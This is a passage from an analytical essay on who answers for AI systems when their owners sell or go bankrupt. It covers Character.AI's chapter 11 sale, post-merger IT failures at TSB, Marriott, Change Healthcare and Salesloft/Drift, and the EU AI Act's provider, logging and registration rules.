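No court decided whether those allegations were true. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, and Jones (2026) notes in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that the court dismissed the case in October. Claimants can also sue individuals. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* names both founders as well as the company, and the company's bankruptcy does not normally release its founders from claims about their own conduct. A licensee that had no part in building the system would be much harder to hold liable.

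### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI's parent company, Character Technologies, filed for chapter 11 in Delaware on October 12, 2026. It had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

The lawsuits had already driven buyers away. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers*, reports that a bank had earlier approached about 28 parties and received one proposal, which came to nothing. According to the company's current banker, the feedback was that "the litigation and regulatory overhang on Character was too great". The banker was asking the court to approve a short auction, so the company had a reason to stress how hard it was to sell. But the explanation is plausible, because a buyer can't easily price lawsuits that nobody has filed yet.

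#### Disney takes the staff and a licence

Disney's opening bid was $20 million for a permanent non-exclusive licence to the code for training, running and safeguarding the chatbots, along with nine patents. *Disney budgets $180m for Character.ai staff, $20m for the bankrupt company* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Disney expects to pay about 65 former Character.ai employees some $180 million over three years, although Disney's own figures of $60 million a year plus a $30 million retention pool add up to $210 million. The payments to staff do not pass through the bankrupt company, so its creditors cannot claim them.

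Creditors cannot easily object to the hiring itself, since a company does not own its employees. But if much of a company's value lies in what its staff know, a buyer can pay the staff for that knowledge and leave little for anyone with a claim against the company. State attorneys general also complained that Disney would keep the staff and collect a $700,000 fee even if another bidder won (Rijo, 2026, *Disney keeps Character.ai's ex-CEO and staff even if outbid, 8 states say*).

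At the end of September the company had 86 full-time employees. *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by the day after the filing, 66 had accepted jobs at Disney and 18 remained. Six of the 18 worked on safety, and the company expected only eight of the 18 to stay until the end of the case. Millions of people were still using the chatbots, but most of the staff who understood them now worked for another company.

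#### What the sale notice left out

In its first draft of the sale notice, the company offered the assets "free and clear of all encumbrances" and gave few details. In October a coalition of states objected that the draft did not mention three features of Disney's proposed sale order: a ban on certain claims by litigants and governments, a bar on successor liability, and approval of releases the company had agreed with Disney. The states wanted the company to send a plain-language notice to people with injury claims and post it on the chatbot platform.

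The company responded by adding ten provisions of the Disney order to the notice. *Character.ai rewrites Disney sale notice after 39 states and DC object* (Rijo, 2026) reports that one of these provisions releases Disney and the staff it hired from the company's own claims, going back to "the beginning of time".

In Delaware, a company's release of its own claims can also limit what injured users can argue. In *Emoral* (2014), people who blamed a food-flavouring chemical for their injuries argued that the buyer of the manufacturer's business was a mere continuation of the manufacturer. The Third Circuit held that this argument belonged to the bankrupt manufacturer's estate, because it would help every creditor equally. The estate had already settled it. Character.AI's release might therefore stop families from arguing that Disney is the company's successor, but it should not stop a claim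 that Disney itself harmed somebody.

Judge Brendan Shannon overruled the states' objections to the auction rules, and the court issued the rules on November 4. The next day the company reproduced the notice on its blog in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Objections to the sale were due by November 18, thirteen days after the post. That is very little time for a parent who has never seen a bankruptcy notice, and a parent might not read the blog. Under the reasoning in the General Motors case, people with claims the company knew about could argue that a blog post was not enough.

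#### The states' conditions and the platform's buyer

The states also set nine conditions for anyone acquiring the platform and its users' data. On November 5 the company filed a standard contract for bidders who wanted the assets outside Disney's licence. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that the contract included none of the nine conditions. Under its terms, the assets were sold "as is" and state investigations did not count as a serious defect in the business. Any protection for users would have to come from elsewhere, such as the judge's order.

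Nine days later the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day, as the opening bidder for the platform. Shannon approved the bidder's role on condition that the company reveal who was behind it. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the backer was an investment firm, Octave Advisors. Using a new company may limit what future claimants can recover. The buyer will answer for what the chatbots do after the sale, but it may own little except the chatbots, and its backers can normally lose only what they invest.

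The opening offer was $10 million in cash plus some of the company's debts. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that the offer put no privacy limits on the buyer. By late November, 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the data sale, according to Giella (2026) in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*.

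Section 363 also restricts the sale of personal information. If a company's privacy policy forbids transferring customers' data to outsiders, the sale must comply with the policy, or the court must appoint a privacy ombudsman and approve the transfer after a hearing. An ombudsman joined the Character.AI case on November 18.

States have won safeguards in such sales before. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, states wanted each customer's express consent to the sale of genetic data, but the company replied that this was impractical with 13 million customers. The American Bankruptcy Institute reports that several states then agreed not to oppose the sale if the buyer accepted safeguards, including a permanent right for customers to delete their genetic data.

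Character.AI's final deal also moved closer to what the states wanted. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said it would not transfer the accounts or associated data of users under 18. Jones argues that this does not go far enough, because models trained on children's conversations may retain traces of those conversations. The states had asked Shannon to exclude such models from the sale, citing cases in which the Federal Trade Commission made companies destroy models built with improperly obtained data.

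#### The auction result

Smirks and Pangs won the auction on December 1. The company valued the bid at over $32 million "in cash and other valuable consideration". The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) gives the cash part as $24.7 million. The remaining $7 million or so is probably mostly debt the buyer agreed to take on, since its opening bid also combined cash with assumed debts. Disney won its licence for the original $20 million.

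| Part of Character.AI | Where it goes if the court approves both sales |
|---|---|
| 66 of the 86 staff | Disney |
| Code for training, safety and running the chatbots; nine patents | Disney gets a non-exclusive licence |
| App, brand, models and 58 infrastructure contracts | Smirks and Pangs |
| Adult users' accounts and chats | Smirks and Pangs |
| Accounts and data of users under 18 | Outside the sale |
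| Cash, sale proceeds and debts the buyer does not take on | The bankrupt company |

The sale would separate all four things that somebody needs in order to answer for the chatbots. Smirks and Pangs would have the power to change or stop the chatbots, but most of the people who know how they work would be at Disney. The bankrupt company would hold most of the money for earlier claims. It would also keep the chats of users under 18, which may be the only evidence of what the chatbots told them. Privacy is a good reason to delete those chats once the company closes, but some of the users may still need them to prove a claim.

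The court moved the hearing on objections to the sales from December 3 and 4 to December 7 and 8. As of December 5 there is no sale order, so nobody yet knows how far one will protect Smirks and Pangs from earlier claims. The company has asked to sell everything free of claims to the fullest extent that section 363 allows, and Disney's proposed order would bar successor liability. A similar bar for the platform's buyer seems likely.

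### Abandoning a running agent

The company had expected to shut the platform down if nobody bid for it. A bankrupt company can also abandon property that is worthless or costs too much to keep. The Supreme Court limited this power in *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986).

Quanta Resources, a waste oil processor, had stored oil contaminated with toxic chemicals in leaking containers at a site in New York City. Its bankruptcy trustee could not sell the site, so he abandoned it, removed the guards and shut down the fire-suppression system. New York State spent about $2.5 million making the site safe. The court ruled by five votes to four that a trustee may not abandon property in breach of a state law "reasonably designed to protect the public health or safety from identified hazards". The majority called this a narrow exception, and it does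 not cover speculative future harm.

No court appears to have applied *Midlantic* to software. It would probably not help with the refund agent, which costs customers money but does not endanger their health or safety. It would be more likely to help with an agent that controls boilers in apartment blocks. If the supplier went bankrupt after engineers had documented a fault that could cause overheating, a state could point to an identified hazard. The state would still need a health or safety law that abandoning the agent would break, and few existing laws were written with software agents in mind.

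Turning an agent off can also be dangerous. If the trustee stops paying the cloud host, the boilers may lose their controls in January. If copies run on the landlords' own computers, the agent may keep running with no one to repair it. In either case, a safe exit takes some money and a few weeks of work, which the other creditors have little reason to pay for.

The law is clearer while the estate still operates the agent. A separate federal statute requires a trustee, or a company managing its own bankruptcy, to follow state law when running the estate's property. The retailer would therefore have to keep applying state consumer law to refunds during its bankruptcy.

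Section 365(n) of the code gives a further right to customers who license software from a bankrupt supplier. They can usually keep using the licensed technology if they go on paying for it, even if the supplier ends the contract. But the supplier does not have to maintain the software or keep its servers running, so the right would be of very little use to a landlord without a working copy of the agent.

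### Whether the price is worth it

The case for free and clear sales is strongest when the alternative is closure. TWA's claimants would have gained little from keeping their claims if American had withdrawn. Disney did not want Character.AI's app, so without another buyer the app would probably have closed, and the estate would have received only Disney's $20 million. The platform sale adds $24.7 million in cash.

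Character.AI's creditors may do better than most. The company had $59.4 million in the bank when it filed and had been losing $8 million to $9 million a month. At that rate, and with the sale money, it could have roughly $75 million at the end of December before lawyers' and bankers' fees. Insurers also reimburse some of its legal settlements. This money might cover the debts listed so far, but nobody knows how much the states' claims and future injury claims will come to.

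The objection is that the buyer can take the product without taking on liability to the people it hurt. As with other asset sales, this also weakens the owners' incentive to prevent harm. The effect is smaller in bankruptcy, because shareholders of an insolvent company usually get nothing anyway. Lenders gain from a higher price, and they may have had little influence over how the company ran its agents.

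A live AI system also differs from the TWA case because its buyer may need the old complaints to find out what is wrong with it. American did not need to study the discrimination settlement behind the vouchers to fly TWA's planes safely. If the order removes any risk to the buyer from the old complaints, the buyer has less reason to read them or keep the logs. The buyer remains liable for new harm, which should make a careful buyer investigate, but one with little money has less to lose.

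A judge can deal with the money and the system separately. Shannon could bar earlier claims against Smirks and Pangs to keep the price high, and still make the sale conditional on the buyer preserving the logs and correcting known faults. Meeting those conditions would cost money, which would lower the price a little, but a bidder can estimate that cost before the auction, unlike the cost of lawsuits that nobody has filed yet.

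## Computer system failures after mergers

After a deal closes, the buyer has to take over the seller's computer systems, which can take years. Meanwhile there are two sets of staff, passwords and security rules, and people can lose track of who looks after what. No regulator appears to have investigated a failed handover of an AI agent. Three of the four cases below concern older systems and apply to agents only by analogy. The fourth, from 2025, concerns an AI chat product that had access to its customers' other software.

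### How two companies join their systems

The work usually has four stages, which often overlap.

1. In the inventory, the buyer lists the systems, accounts, contracts and data that it is getting.
2. During temporary service, the seller keeps running some systems for the buyer, usually for a fee, until the buyer can manage without it.
3. In the migration, the buyer moves data and users to other systems.
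4. At the switch-off, somebody shuts down the old systems and cancels their accounts.

Stefan Henningsson, Philip Yetton and Peter Wynne reviewed about three decades of research on integrating computer systems after mergers in the Journal of Information Technology in 2018. A buyer can absorb the acquired company's systems into its own, keep both sets running, choose the best systems from each, or build something new. Much of the research consists of case studies, which can explain how a particular integration went wrong but cannot show how often that happens.

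Suppose the furniture retailer agrees to run the refund agent for the buyer for six months after the June sale. The inventory lists the agent as "refund agent, cloud-hosted". It now decides refunds for the buyer's customers, but the retailer's engineers hold the passwords. The engineers have little reason to study a system they will give up in December, and the buyer's staff have little reason to ask about it while it seems to work.

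During temporary service, while the seller is still running everything, companies probably lose most of their knowledge of who owns what. An inventory describes the systems on one date and seldom names the person who knows why a setting is there, and that person may leave during this period. The buyer discovers the loss at the migration, when someone has to decide what to do with each system. Switching off the old systems can then destroy the remaining records. This is an inference from how the stages work, since nobody seems to have measured it.

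### TSB

Lloyds Banking Group spun off TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, in June 2014 but continued to run its computer systems as a temporary service for nearly four years. TSB had the right to use those systems until 2024. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in July 2015, partly because it expected to gain financially from moving TSB to Sabadell's own platform. It wanted to complete the move by the end of 2017.

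Most of what is known comes from two regulators. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2022) focuses on how the bank treated its customers, while the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022) focuses on the bank's safety.

Sabadell's technology subsidiary, SABIS, built a British version of the platform with the help of 85 outside companies, although it had never managed a large group of British subcontractors. TSB later acknowledged that it had based its first target date, in November 2017, on "very little information". When TSB saw that it would miss that date, it publicly promised to move in early 2018. Its board approved a new plan almost a month after that promise. Tests that should have run one after another ran at the same time, and the last ended the day before the board met to approve the move.

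TSB moved its customers off Lloyds' systems over the weekend of April 20–22, 2018. The account data arrived correctly, but many customers could not reach their accounts. Williams (2019), in *TSB board ‘lacked common sense’ in lead-up to IT meltdown*, put the number locked out at two million. Customers telephoned instead, and when the phone lines were overloaded they queued in branches, where the systems were also faulty. TSB could not reverse the move, and its instructions for handling incidents covered only the first 48 hours.

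TSB did not resume normal service until December 10. By the following April it had received 225,492 complaints and paid customers £32.7 million in redress. Tech Monitor puts the total cost to the bank at £366 million.

Much of the trouble came from two data centres that were supposed to be identical, so that either could take over from the other. TSB (2019) admitted that parts of the two centres had inconsistent settings. The bank had planned to test both centres running together, but a few weeks before the move it accepted a proposal from SABIS to test only one. The Financial Conduct Authority thinks the full test would probably have found the fault.

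TSB's IT staff saw the change as purely technical. They made the decision outside the committee responsible for it, without recording it or referring it to anyone more senior. They had considered the risk that a full test would disrupt live services, but not the risk of leaving the test out.

TSB had also changed who vouched for the tests. At first, the head of each business function had to confirm that the platform met that function's needs under a realistic load. From February 2018, the heads still signed off the needs, but the IT function confirmed which of them the tests had covered. The board had a 972-page memorandum recommending the move when it approved it, but does not seem to have known about this change.

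TSB did not have full design documents for the new data centres, so it had little else to rely on if testing failed. It had agreed to accept records of the data centres' settings instead, and then did not insist on getting all of them. TSB could not tell from settings alone whether SABIS had built what it had ordered, and engineers had less information to work from when something broke.

TSB's board commissioned a review from the law firm Slaughter and May, which reported in November 2019. According to Credit Strategy's *TSB IT system not ready for 2018 migration report finds*, the firm concluded that the platform could not yet support all of TSB's customers and that SABIS was not ready to run it. The board disagreed with parts of the report and put more weight on the inconsistent data centres. It also pointed to nine successful rehearsals and early transfers and a pilot with more than 1,600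 employees, though a pilot of that size gives little evidence of how a system will cope with millions of customers.

In December 2022 two regulators fined TSB a total of £48.65 million, after a 30% discount for settling. According to the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority fined it £29.75 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £18.9 million.

#### The fine on TSB's chief information officer

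The Prudential Regulation Authority also fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, £81,620 after a similar discount. Under the UK regime for senior managers, a written statement made him responsible for designing and managing the migration. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) says he was also responsible for the relationship with SABIS and was the named owner of the risk that the migration would make the bank's systems unstable.

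On April 5, 2018, SABIS wrote to TSB that it was confident the platform was ready. Some tests were unfinished, and parts of the letter described work that SABIS and its suppliers expected to do but had not done. The letter was not in the board's papers, and Abarca told the board in one paragraph that the bank could rely on it. He had not checked whether SABIS had questioned its suppliers' assurances. Earlier services on the new platform had run into problems, but he did not make sure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS afterwards.

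Abarca ran SABIS's Spanish company until he joined TSB in 2015. A past link like this is a good reason to have somebody else check a supplier's assurances, although the regulator did not say that it affected his judgement.

Unlike many companies, TSB therefore had a senior person whose written duties covered exactly what went wrong. The regulator could hold that person to account afterwards, but having someone responsible did not prevent the failure. The bank later took direct control of its IT operations.

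### Marriott and Starwood

The hotel company Marriott announced in November 2015 that it would buy a rival, Starwood, for $12.2 billion. An intruder had been inside Starwood's network since July 2014. The purchase closed on September 23, 2016, and Marriott discovered the intrusion on September 7, 2018. It had lasted about 26 months under Starwood's ownership and almost two years under Marriott's. The intruder reached 339 million guest records, including more than 5.25 million unencrypted passport numbers.

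These dates and figures come from the US Federal Trade Commission's complaint, *In the Matter of Marriott International, Inc*. They are allegations that no court has tested, because Marriott settled.

Marriott had some warning. Four days after it announced the deal, Starwood told customers about a different intrusion, which had lasted 14 months and exposed the payment card details of more than 40,000 people. Marriott then had ten months to examine Starwood's security before the deal closed. After closing, it took control of Starwood's network and began a two-year project to bring some of Starwood's systems into its own. The FTC alleges that the two companies were repeatedly slow to close former employees' accounts, and that poor monitoring kept them from noticing intruders for years.

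The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), fined Marriott £18.4 million in October 2020. Stephenson Harwood's *An analysis of the Monetary Penalty Notice* (2020) explains how the ICO reached that sum. The ICO first proposed £99.2 million but later dropped an unpublished method based on turnover. It then started from £28 million, took off 20% for Marriott's response to the breach and other mitigating factors, and reduced the fine further because of the pandemic.

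The ICO's findings cover only May 25 to September 17, 2018, less than four months of an intrusion that lasted more than four years. The period starts on May 25 because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect that day, and the date of the purchase played no part. The ICO did not have to decide whether a buyer is responsible for the years before it owned a system.

The ICO held Marriott "wholly responsible" for those four months. Marriott had hired the consultancy Accenture to manage the reservation database, but the ICO ruled that this did not reduce Marriott's responsibility. Marriott had also planned to move the data and retire Starwood's systems before the new law applied, but the project ran late. The ICO replied that data protection law still covers a system that is due to be retired. It also concluded that checking an acquired system is not a "one-off" requirement that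 ends soon after the purchase (quoted in Clifford Chance, 2020).

In the United States, the law firm Alston & Bird (2024) reads the FTC's complaint as using the history of the deal to hold Marriott responsible for incidents before the purchase as well. The FTC also named Starwood, which still exists as a Marriott subsidiary. Marriott paid $52 million to 49 states and the District of Columbia (Perkins Coie, *FTC and State Coalition Settle Data Breach Cases with Marriott*). The FTC's final order requires both companies to run a comprehensive security programme.

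Some of Marriott's security failures had little to do with the merger. Intruders also got into Marriott's own network in 2018 and again in 2020, using the logins of employees at a franchised hotel, and took more than 5.2 million guest records.

### Change Healthcare

Change Healthcare passes medical claims and payments between American doctors, pharmacies and insurers. UnitedHealth Group, the owner of a large health insurer, bought it in October 2022 for $13 billion. On February 12, 2024, criminals used a stolen login to enter Change's network through a website for remote access. Nine days later, they locked its systems and demanded a ransom.

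UnitedHealth required multi-factor authentication, a second check in addition to the password, throughout the group, but the acquired website did not have it. Roll Call's *Change Healthcare lacked safeguards even as it gave security advice* (2024) notes that Change was publishing articles about the importance of security in health care around the time of the purchase. UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, told senators that Change was a 40-year-old company with many generations of technology, and that UnitedHealth could not verify Change's security practices before buying it.

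That explains why UnitedHealth might have missed the problem before the purchase, but not why the website still lacked multifactor authentication sixteen months later. The company was still trying to work that out on the day of the hearing, according to MPR News' *Change Healthcare cyberattack was due to a lack of multifactor authentication* (2024). According to the law firm Nixon Peabody's *Change Healthcare cybersecurity breach impact on healthcare providers* (2025), Witty acknowledged that it took nine days to notice the intruders partly because security procedures had not been updated after the acquisition.

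UnitedHealth disconnected Change's data centres at once. In *Testimony of Andrew Witty* (2024), its chief executive said there was no evidence that the attack had spread to the rest of the group. But disconnecting Change also stopped the payments that many doctors and hospitals depended on. Some pharmacists had to submit claims by hand, and at least one rural practice struggled to pay its staff. By April 26 UnitedHealth had advanced more than $6.5 billion to health care providers. It also paid a $22 million ransom, and Witty took personal responsibility for that decision.

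The breach affected about 192.7 million people, well over half the US population, according to the final count reported in Becker's Hospital Review's *Change Healthcare data breach toll reaches 192.7 million*. The US health department's *Change Healthcare Cybersecurity Incident Frequently Asked Questions* explains that organisations such as patients' doctors and insurers are ultimately responsible for notifying them, even when the breach happens at a contractor. Those organisations could delegate the job to Change, and UnitedHealth offered to do it for them, but they first needed Change to tell them whose data it had lost. The department opened investigations of both Change and UnitedHealth.

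### Salesloft and Drift

Salesloft, an American sales software company, bought Drift in February 2024. Drift supplied an AI chatbot that talked to visitors on companies' websites and passed the information it gathered to the companies' other software. To do this, Drift stored tokens that gave access to its customers' accounts on other services, including Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records.

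In August 2025 an intruder used stolen Drift tokens to copy data from those Salesforce accounts for about ten days. Google's security researchers estimated that the theft might have affected more than 700 organisations. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on August 20, and Salesloft took Drift offline in early September. Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm, investigated for Salesloft and traced the intrusion back to March. It also found that Drift's systems were separate from those of Salesloft's main product.

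This case is the closest of the four to one involving an AI agent, although the chatbot did not malfunction. The thief needed only the access that customers had given the chatbot. A company that connected Drift in 2023 had trusted an independent firm with a key to its customer records. The key kept working after Salesloft bought Drift, and the company did not have to approve the new owner.

There is no public finding that the acquisition caused the theft, and Drift might have lost the tokens even if it had stayed independent. Drift's customers bore some of the responsibility, because they had to explain the loss to their own clients. The internet company Cloudflare, for example, apologised and accepted responsibility for its choice of tools. It found 104 of its access keys in the stolen data and replaced them all.

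### Whether mergers cause more failures

Companies that never merge also suffer outages and thefts, so four disasters cannot show that mergers are dangerous. To look for a pattern, Nan Clement, then a doctoral researcher in economics at the University of Texas at Dallas, combined records of American hospital mergers from 2010 to 2022 with the data breaches that hospitals had reported to the US health department. Among hospitals that merged at some point, she compared the two years around each merger's closing, one before and one after, with other periods.

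The probability of a breach at merging hospitals was about 6% during those two years and 3% outside them. Comparing these hospitals with themselves at other times is better than comparing them with hospitals that never merge, which may be richer or better run. But a hospital may choose to merge because it is in trouble, and the same trouble could weaken its security. The government's public list also includes only breaches that affect at least 500 people. Hospitals might also find more old breaches during a merger because they are examining their systems.

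Breaches in the year before closing are also hard to explain by the joining of systems, since the hospitals are still separate. Clement found that hacking rose along with internet searches for the hospital being bought, which suggests that publicity about the deal attracts criminals. Incompatible systems and distracted staff may add to the risk. Her study supports extra care from the announcement onwards, but it cannot show how many breaches happened because nobody knew who owned a system.

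Consultants often cite a much higher failure rate for mergers, 70% to 90%. Clayton Christensen and colleagues repeated it in the Harvard Business Review in 2011, attributing it to "study after study" without naming the studies. A frequently cited 1999 report by the accounting firm KPMG shows how such figures arise. KPMG judged large international deals by the buyer's share price relative to its industry, and found that 17% had added value, 30% had made no clear difference and 53% had reduced value. Adding the last two groups gives a "failure" rate of 83%, which counts deals that made no clear difference as failures. When KPMG asked executives about their own deals, 82% considered them successful.

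Better evidence comes from a 2004 paper in which David King and three colleagues combined the results of 93 studies. They found that, on average, buying another company did not improve the buyer's performance and may have slightly reduced it. The sellers' shareholders usually do well, because buyers pay more than the market price. "Most mergers fail" is therefore true only under a demanding definition of failure. None of these figures measures how well computer systems were combined. A buyer can overpay for a company and still join the two companies' systems perfectly, and TSB's customers could have been locked out even if the deal had been very profitable for Sabadell.

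### Failures of ownership and ordinary failures

A failure of ownership happens when people do not know who is responsible for a system, or when the responsible person lacks the information or power to look after it. The four cases combine failures of ownership with ordinary engineering and security mistakes.

| Case | Ordinary failure | Failure of ownership |
|---|---|---|
| TSB | Faulty settings, coding errors and too little capacity | IT staff dropped a vital test without telling the people responsible for the risk |
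| Marriott | Poor monitoring and access controls, many of them older than the purchase | Marriott controlled the network for almost two years without finding the intruder |
| Change Healthcare | A remote login without a second check | Nobody made sure that the group's security rule reached the acquired website |
| Salesloft and Drift | The theft of stored tokens | None established, though customers' permissions continued automatically under a new owner |

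Change Healthcare is the clearest example of a security gap that a merger left open. The group's rules already required the fix, which was technically routine, and the buyer had the money for it. Yet sixteen months after the purchase, the company could not explain why no one had applied it. One person with a list of Change's remote logins, assigned to check each against the group's rules, would probably have found the gap.

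At TSB, by contrast, everyone knew who owned the risk, so adding more names to the chart would not have helped much. The key decision bypassed the formal process because the people making it did not recognise it as a risk. A rule that nobody could drop a planned test without written approval from the risk's owner might have helped, provided that the owner asked harder questions than Abarca asked about SABIS's letter.

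The Marriott case looks more like a security failure inherited through the acquisition. Marriott knew it was responsible for the network and had paid a contractor to manage the database, but alerts covered only the parts that held payment card data, so someone could copy passport numbers without triggering one.

In all four cases a company with a legal duty still existed, and the larger ones could pay heavy fines or compensation, but the companies had lost knowledge or effective control of the systems. Knight Capital neglected its disused trading code without going through a merger, but a merger makes such neglect more likely by adding unfamiliar systems while the people who understand them are leaving.

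### What carries over to AI agents

An acquired agent can have the same faults as an acquired website, such as a login that breaks the buyer's security rules or a key that still works for a former employee. A buyer that waits for the full migration before checking for these faults repeats Marriott's mistake. The refund agent can move money from the first day after the sale, so the buyer needs to check the agent's access to the payment processor that day, even if it plans to replace the agent in December.

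Neglect is also more dangerous with an agent. An unattended reservation database does nothing until someone uses or attacks it, but the refund agent keeps making decisions. If it handles 200 requests a day and wrongly refuses 2% of them, it will wrongly refuse about 720 customers over a six-month temporary service, even without an intruder. The service would appear to work normally throughout, whereas TSB knew within hours that something was wrong.

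Agents often need wide access to do their work, and one supplier may hold access for hundreds of customers, as Drift did. An agent can also combine permissions that people used to hold separately. The refund agent both reads complaints and pays refunds, whereas a clerk who could only read complaints might have had to ask a colleague to pay the refund, and the colleague could have noticed a mistake.

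In other respects, agents should be easier to take over than a bank's platform. If they all run through one system, an administrator can list them, see what each can access and stop any of them within minutes. The buyer of the refund agent can often return to the old version, whereas TSB could not go back to Lloyds's system. The buyer can also have the agent recommend refunds for a month while staff make the decisions.

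These advantages depend on decisions that somebody must make before the sale. A central list shows only the agents that use the central system. Stopping an agent also creates work, as UnitedHealth found on a far larger scale when it disconnected Change. If each of those 200 refund requests takes a person six minutes, the buyer needs 20 hours of staff time a day, or about three full-time employees. A buyer without those employees will be reluctant to switch the agent off.

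The refund agent is riskiest during the temporary service, when the retailer runs it but its mistakes affect the buyer's customers. The buyer should therefore be able to cut off the agent's access to payments without the retailer's help from the day of the sale. The service agreement should also name one person at each company who can order the agent stopped, and require the retailer to send the buyer a copy of the logs every day. Both companies should test stopping the agent once before the sale closes, while the engineers who built it can still explain what happens to a half-finished refund.

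## AI and product liability law when the company changes

Marriott was responsible for Starwood's network because data protection law puts its duties on whoever controls the data at the time. The newer laws on AI and defective software similarly mostly attach duties to a role, such as supplying an AI system or training a model. They have few rules for what happens when the company in that role sells its business or dissolves. No court appears to have applied any of them to such a case, so the conclusions here are based on the wording of the laws.

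### Which agents the EU AI Act covers

Most of the EU AI Act's duties apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. Annex I lists laws on products such as medical devices and lifts, in which an AI safety component can be high-risk. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for Annex III and August 2, 2028 for Annex I.

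The refund agent falls under neither annex. But suppose the furniture retailer also rents an agent that screens job applicants in the EU. The software firm that supplies it under its own name is the provider, and the retailer is the deployer. If the retailer had built the hiring agent itself on a rented model, the retailer would be both, because a company that puts a system into service under its own name also counts as a provider.

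The Act largely exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before the new dates, unless somebody significantly changes their design afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. A change of owner doesn't count as a design change, so a company that buys an old AI hiring agent can keep the exemption by leaving the agent as it is, which gives the company a reason not to improve it.

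### When a buyer becomes the provider

The Act has no article on mergers or sales. Article 25 comes closest. Under the current wording, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a company becomes the provider of a system that somebody else supplied if it does any of the following:

- it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system;
- it substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk;
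- it changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

Buying the system does not by itself make the buyer its provider, so the form of the deal matters. After a share sale, the software firm is still the provider. After a statutory merger, company law transfers the firm's duties to the surviving company. In an asset sale, a buyer that relaunches the hiring agent under its own name becomes the provider. A buyer that also acquires the old brand and keeps selling under it would probably count as the provider for new customers.

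The provider is harder to identify when customers already run their own copies. If the buyer of the code neither rebrands nor modifies those copies, the seller apparently remains their provider, even though it no longer owns the code and has lost its engineers. If the seller then dissolves, the copies have no provider.

Once a new provider takes over, the original one stops being the provider of that system but must help its successor by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. The buyer of an agent needs much the same help. Since the 2026 amendments, a company that breaks the duty to help risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies.

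The threat of a fine will achieve little if the original provider has no engineers left, as can happen after a licence-and-hire deal. A provider also owes no help if it clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one, so suppliers of general-purpose agents have an obvious reason to put that in their terms.

Article 25 also lets a seller hand its duties to a weaker company, because it does not require a new provider to have money or experienced staff. A newly formed company like the buyer of Character.AI's platform could therefore qualify. The seller is presumably still responsible for breaches before the handover. The sale contract can allocate the provider's duties differently if the buyer only changes the name on the system, but the article makes no such exception for a buyer that modifies the system.

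Broadly, a modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. Replacing a retired model could qualify, since a new model can produce different decisions in the same cases. A retailer that swapped the model behind its rented hiring agent might therefore become the provider without realising it. The EU's AI Office was still drafting guidelines on this in June 2026, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

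The Act has separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, such as the one behind the refund agent, but does not specify who must comply after somebody modifies the model. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that, under a European Commission guideline, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original training. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* notes that the company's duties then cover only the modification. The test does not help with a company that buys a finished model and changes nothing.

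### Documents, logs and the people in charge

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18* requires providers of high-risk systems to keep their technical documentation, quality management records and declaration of conformity available to the authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. Each member state must decide how the documents stay available if a provider established there goes bankrupt or stops operating. The same applies to a foreign provider's appointed representative in the EU.

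The documents kept under this article should record how the provider designed and tested the hiring agent. They will not show why the agent rejected a particular applicant, because that information is in the logs. The article also gives rejected applicants no right to the documents. The ten-year retention period starts when the system goes on the market, so the documents for an agent supplied in 2028 could be deleted in 2038 while the agent is still rejecting applicants.

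The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months. Even six months would have been too short for the March customer. After an asset sale, the buyer may control only the logs that the seller agreed to transfer.

Article 26 also requires a deployer to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This is the Act's nearest equivalent to a responsible officer. A company whose only trained overseer leaves would have to find another, and a buyer takes on the duty when it starts using the agent under its own authority. It is less clear who the deployer is if the seller runs the agent for the buyer for six months after the sale. The seller's staff operate the agent, but it screens the buyer's applicants, so both companies could plausibly count as deployers.

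If a hiring agent causes a serious incident, the deployer must tell the provider first and then the authorities. If the deployer cannot reach the provider, it must report directly to the authority, according to the German engineering association VDE. The authority therefore still learns of the incident if the provider has gone, but there may be nobody who can repair the agent.

### Registration and supervision

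Article 49, set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 49 Registration*, requires a provider to register itself and its system in an EU database before supplying a system for most Annex III uses. The postponement does not name this article, but the rules that define high-risk systems start only in December 2027, so the duty has little practical effect before then. Statewatch's *Annex II* reproduces the list of required details, which include the provider's name and contact details. The entry must be kept up to date, which a provider that has dissolved cannot do.

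Deployers register only if they are public bodies, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*. If the retailer sold the part of its business that uses the hiring agent, the database would not change. A rejected applicant could find the software firm in the database but not the company that rejected them.

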